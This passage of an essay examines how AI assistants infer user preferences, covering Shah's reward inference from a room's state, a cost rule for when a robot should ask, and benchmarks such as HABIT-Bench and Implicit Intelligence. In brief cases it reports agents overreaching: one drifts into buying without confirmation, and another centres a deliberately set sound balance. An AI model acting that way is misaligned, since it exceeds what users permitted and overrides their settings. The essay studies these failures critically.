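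A reader asked Shah how inferring rewards from a single state compares with attaching recording devices to many people and inferring their rewards from months or years of behaviour. Shah replied that recordings should do better for the same period because they contain far more data. The reader pointed out that reading a state may be much cheaper, so the same budget might buy evidence about a longer past, and that additional recordings become less useful after a while. Shah still expected recordings to do much better. He thought slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions would cause big errors in a reward inferred from one state, but that this was probably less true of recordings.

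The apple example supports his point. Their ratio depends heavily on T, but anyone with a recording could see how many apples Alice picked and how long she took. Shah saw one possible advantage in using the state. A reward that mostly favors keeping things the same captures less of what people care about, but it may do less harm when a machine pursues it single-mindedly. He still expected both rewards to be bad objectives.

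### Deciding when to ask

Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell Alice when the two rewards conflict and ask her what she wants, instead of combining them. If the algorithm sampled many possible sets of weights, it could find two kinds of feature worth asking about. The first kind has weights that the state leaves uncertain. For example, in the room with the toy train, the robot might ask whether Alice dislikes using up batteries or just wants the train to run. The second kind has weights that seem clear from the state but conflict with the instruction. An algorithm that ignores inertia might put the sofa in this second group.

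Questions are a nuisance, so the robot needs some idea of when one is worthwhile. Suppose it is considering putting Alice's spice jars in alphabetical order, and let p be the probability that she would rather keep them as they are. If she would, changing them costs her h. If she wouldn't, leaving them alone costs her b, the benefit she would have had. The expected loss is p · h if the robot goes ahead and (1 − p) · b if it doesn't. If Alice answers truthfully, a question avoids both losses. When the question costs her q in annoyance, the robot should ask if

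q < min(p · h, (1 − p) · b)

With h = 10, b = 2 and q = 1, the robot should ask if p is between 10% and 50%. Below 10% it should go ahead, and above 50% it should leave the jars alone. If the robot could easily put them back, h might be only 2, and asking would never be worthwhile. A robot that can undo its changes needs to ask much less often than one that is about to throw something away.

A machine can use an answer later only if it can find it again. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), current memory systems give a personal agent only a small advantage in choosing the kind of interaction a user wants. They retrieve details of earlier sessions, such as which tasks the agent did and when, but rarely the preferences the user stated in those sessions. In some cases, every system tested had stored the preference but failed to retrieve it in time.

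The opposite problem is applying an answer too widely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how an agent can gradually come to treat a preference for a fast checkout as permission to buy things without confirmation. One safeguard is to store the reasons along with the conclusion. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that does this by recording the evidence, scope and current status of each belief about a user. If Alice's robot had recorded that it inferred she likes apples from the empty basket last Tuesday, it could identify that belief as one to reconsider when a neighbour says the basket wasn't empty.

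### What current assistants do with repeated behaviour

Most assistants built since 2025 have more to work with than the state of a room, including logs, screenshots and past conversations. Their designers have a good reason to infer preferences from these records. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, that stated preferences are often highly informative but sparse, so designers frequently rely on behaviour instead. However, a log of what somebody keeps doing doesn't show whether she likes doing it.

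*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches a person's screen and learns when to offer help. As Coco learns, a language model condenses its detailed rules about the person into a short description, and one of the model's instructions is "Do not treat a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference." This is sensible, since someone who opens the same spreadsheet every morning may do so only because her employer keeps the accounts there.

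Coco does use repetition in another way, treating repeated operations in the person's past activity as one sign that it should have offered help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this finds possible opportunities to help, not confirmed preferences.

Ten people used Coco for a week. A thumbs-up counted as a welcome offer, a dismissal or thumbs-down as an unwelcome one, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed opportunity. The F1 score calculated from these counts is high only if Coco makes few unwelcome offers and misses few opportunities. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. This is encouraging evidence about the timing of Coco's offers, although people may have wanted help more often than they asked for it. It isn't evidence that the instruction about recurring applications works, because the score covers the whole system and measures only when it offers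 help.

One of the researchers also examined a week of their own use of Coco, which shows how a clue on the screen can mislead. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant the user would welcome help. By the fifth, it had learned to help when the user was filling in a TODO and to stay silent when the user was scrolling through the whole document. The word was on the screen in both cases, and only the user's activity distinguished them.

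*PersonalAlign* (2026) gives nearly the opposite instruction to a language model that summarizes a person's usage records. If several apps appear interchangeable but the person uses one significantly more often for a specific task, the model should treat that as a preference. Requiring the apps to appear interchangeable is a partial check on what else she could have chosen. But a person may use the map app that came with her phone for years without trying another, and a model following this instruction would count that as a preference. Both instructions are too simple. How often she opens the map app is better evidence of a preference if she has another one on her phone and has used both, and worse evidence if somebody else chose the first one for her.

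*HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a system can tell what people do repeatedly from what they prefer. It contains 114 artificial users with long histories of tasks involving food, finance, software and travel. For each later request, a language model has to choose one of four actions. The wrong ones include following a choice the user has since replaced, applying a habit outside the situations it belongs to, and treating a suggestion she never accepted as her decision. In the food histories, for example, the evidence about a stable habit includes three confirmations from the user, one exception and a suggestion from the assistant that she rejected.

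Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best of eight memory systems averaged 33.6% across the four subjects. With GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the two main models, a compressed version of the whole history did better, at 42%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the other model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the relevant evidence directly, it was right on 39% to 58% of the questions, depending on the subject, so finding the evidence was evidently only part of the difficulty. Two human reviewers, working independently with packets of evidence, agreed on about 93% or more of the questions that both thought had a clear answer, so the evidence did usually point to one action.

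The model was right at least 98% of the time when it received a description of the habit, but the description included the required action, so this result shows only that the model could match a given answer to one of four options. Stronger models might do better throughout. The benchmark also treats a habit as something the user has endorsed, so it tests whether a system can separate confirmed choices from outdated, exceptional or merely suggested ones. It is less informative about people who keep doing something they would change if they stopped to think about it.

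Other tests of personalization avoid the problem by design. Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTARENA*, gave web agents 480 tasks that made sense only in light of a user's past activity, such as estimating a journey time for someone who always cycles. The agents completed at most 15.6% of the tasks when they had to infer the preference and up to 82.9% when they were told it. People who looked at 60 of the same histories identified the preference 86% of the time on average. But Shin and colleagues had produced the histories by telling a language model what its user preferred and having it browse accordingly. Every history therefore reflected a real preference, so the test can't show whether an agent mistakes habit or accident for preference.

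Some household assistants make a similar assumption. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes a simulated assistant that interprets ambiguous requests, such as "place a fruit on the table", by generalizing from what each person has used before. If someone regularly eats oranges in the afternoon and there are none left, it can offer her an apple instead of crisps. When it still can't tell which object a person means, it asks. Fu and Sridharan report that it consistently does better than systems based on language models alone. Inferring from the oranges that she likes healthy snacks seems reasonable if there were also crisps in the cupboard on those afternoons, but she may have eaten oranges because they were the only snack in the house.

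### Leaving existing arrangements alone

An assistant can fail more simply, by changing a setting without considering why it was there. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements the user hadn't mentioned. For instance, someone who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found three patterns, one of which was that agents changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary or conditional.

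The researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and those models now have successors. The results therefore don't estimate how often assistants fail at ordinary requests. The researchers also didn't let the agents ask the user anything, reasoning that many assistants work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. An agent that would have stopped to ask before deleting a file got no credit for it.

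One of their examples shows how easily an assistant can overlook the evidence in a setting. A user wants to share a colleague's earphones so they can listen to a podcast with one ear each. The phone's sound balance is at 0.85, well to the right of centre. In the published run, the agent described the balance as skewed and centred it. The scoring required this because both listeners needed to hear the podcast. But a phone's balance doesn't normally shift to the right by itself. The owner may have set it there because she hears badly in one ear, and none of the scoring criteria required the agent to restore the setting after the podcast.
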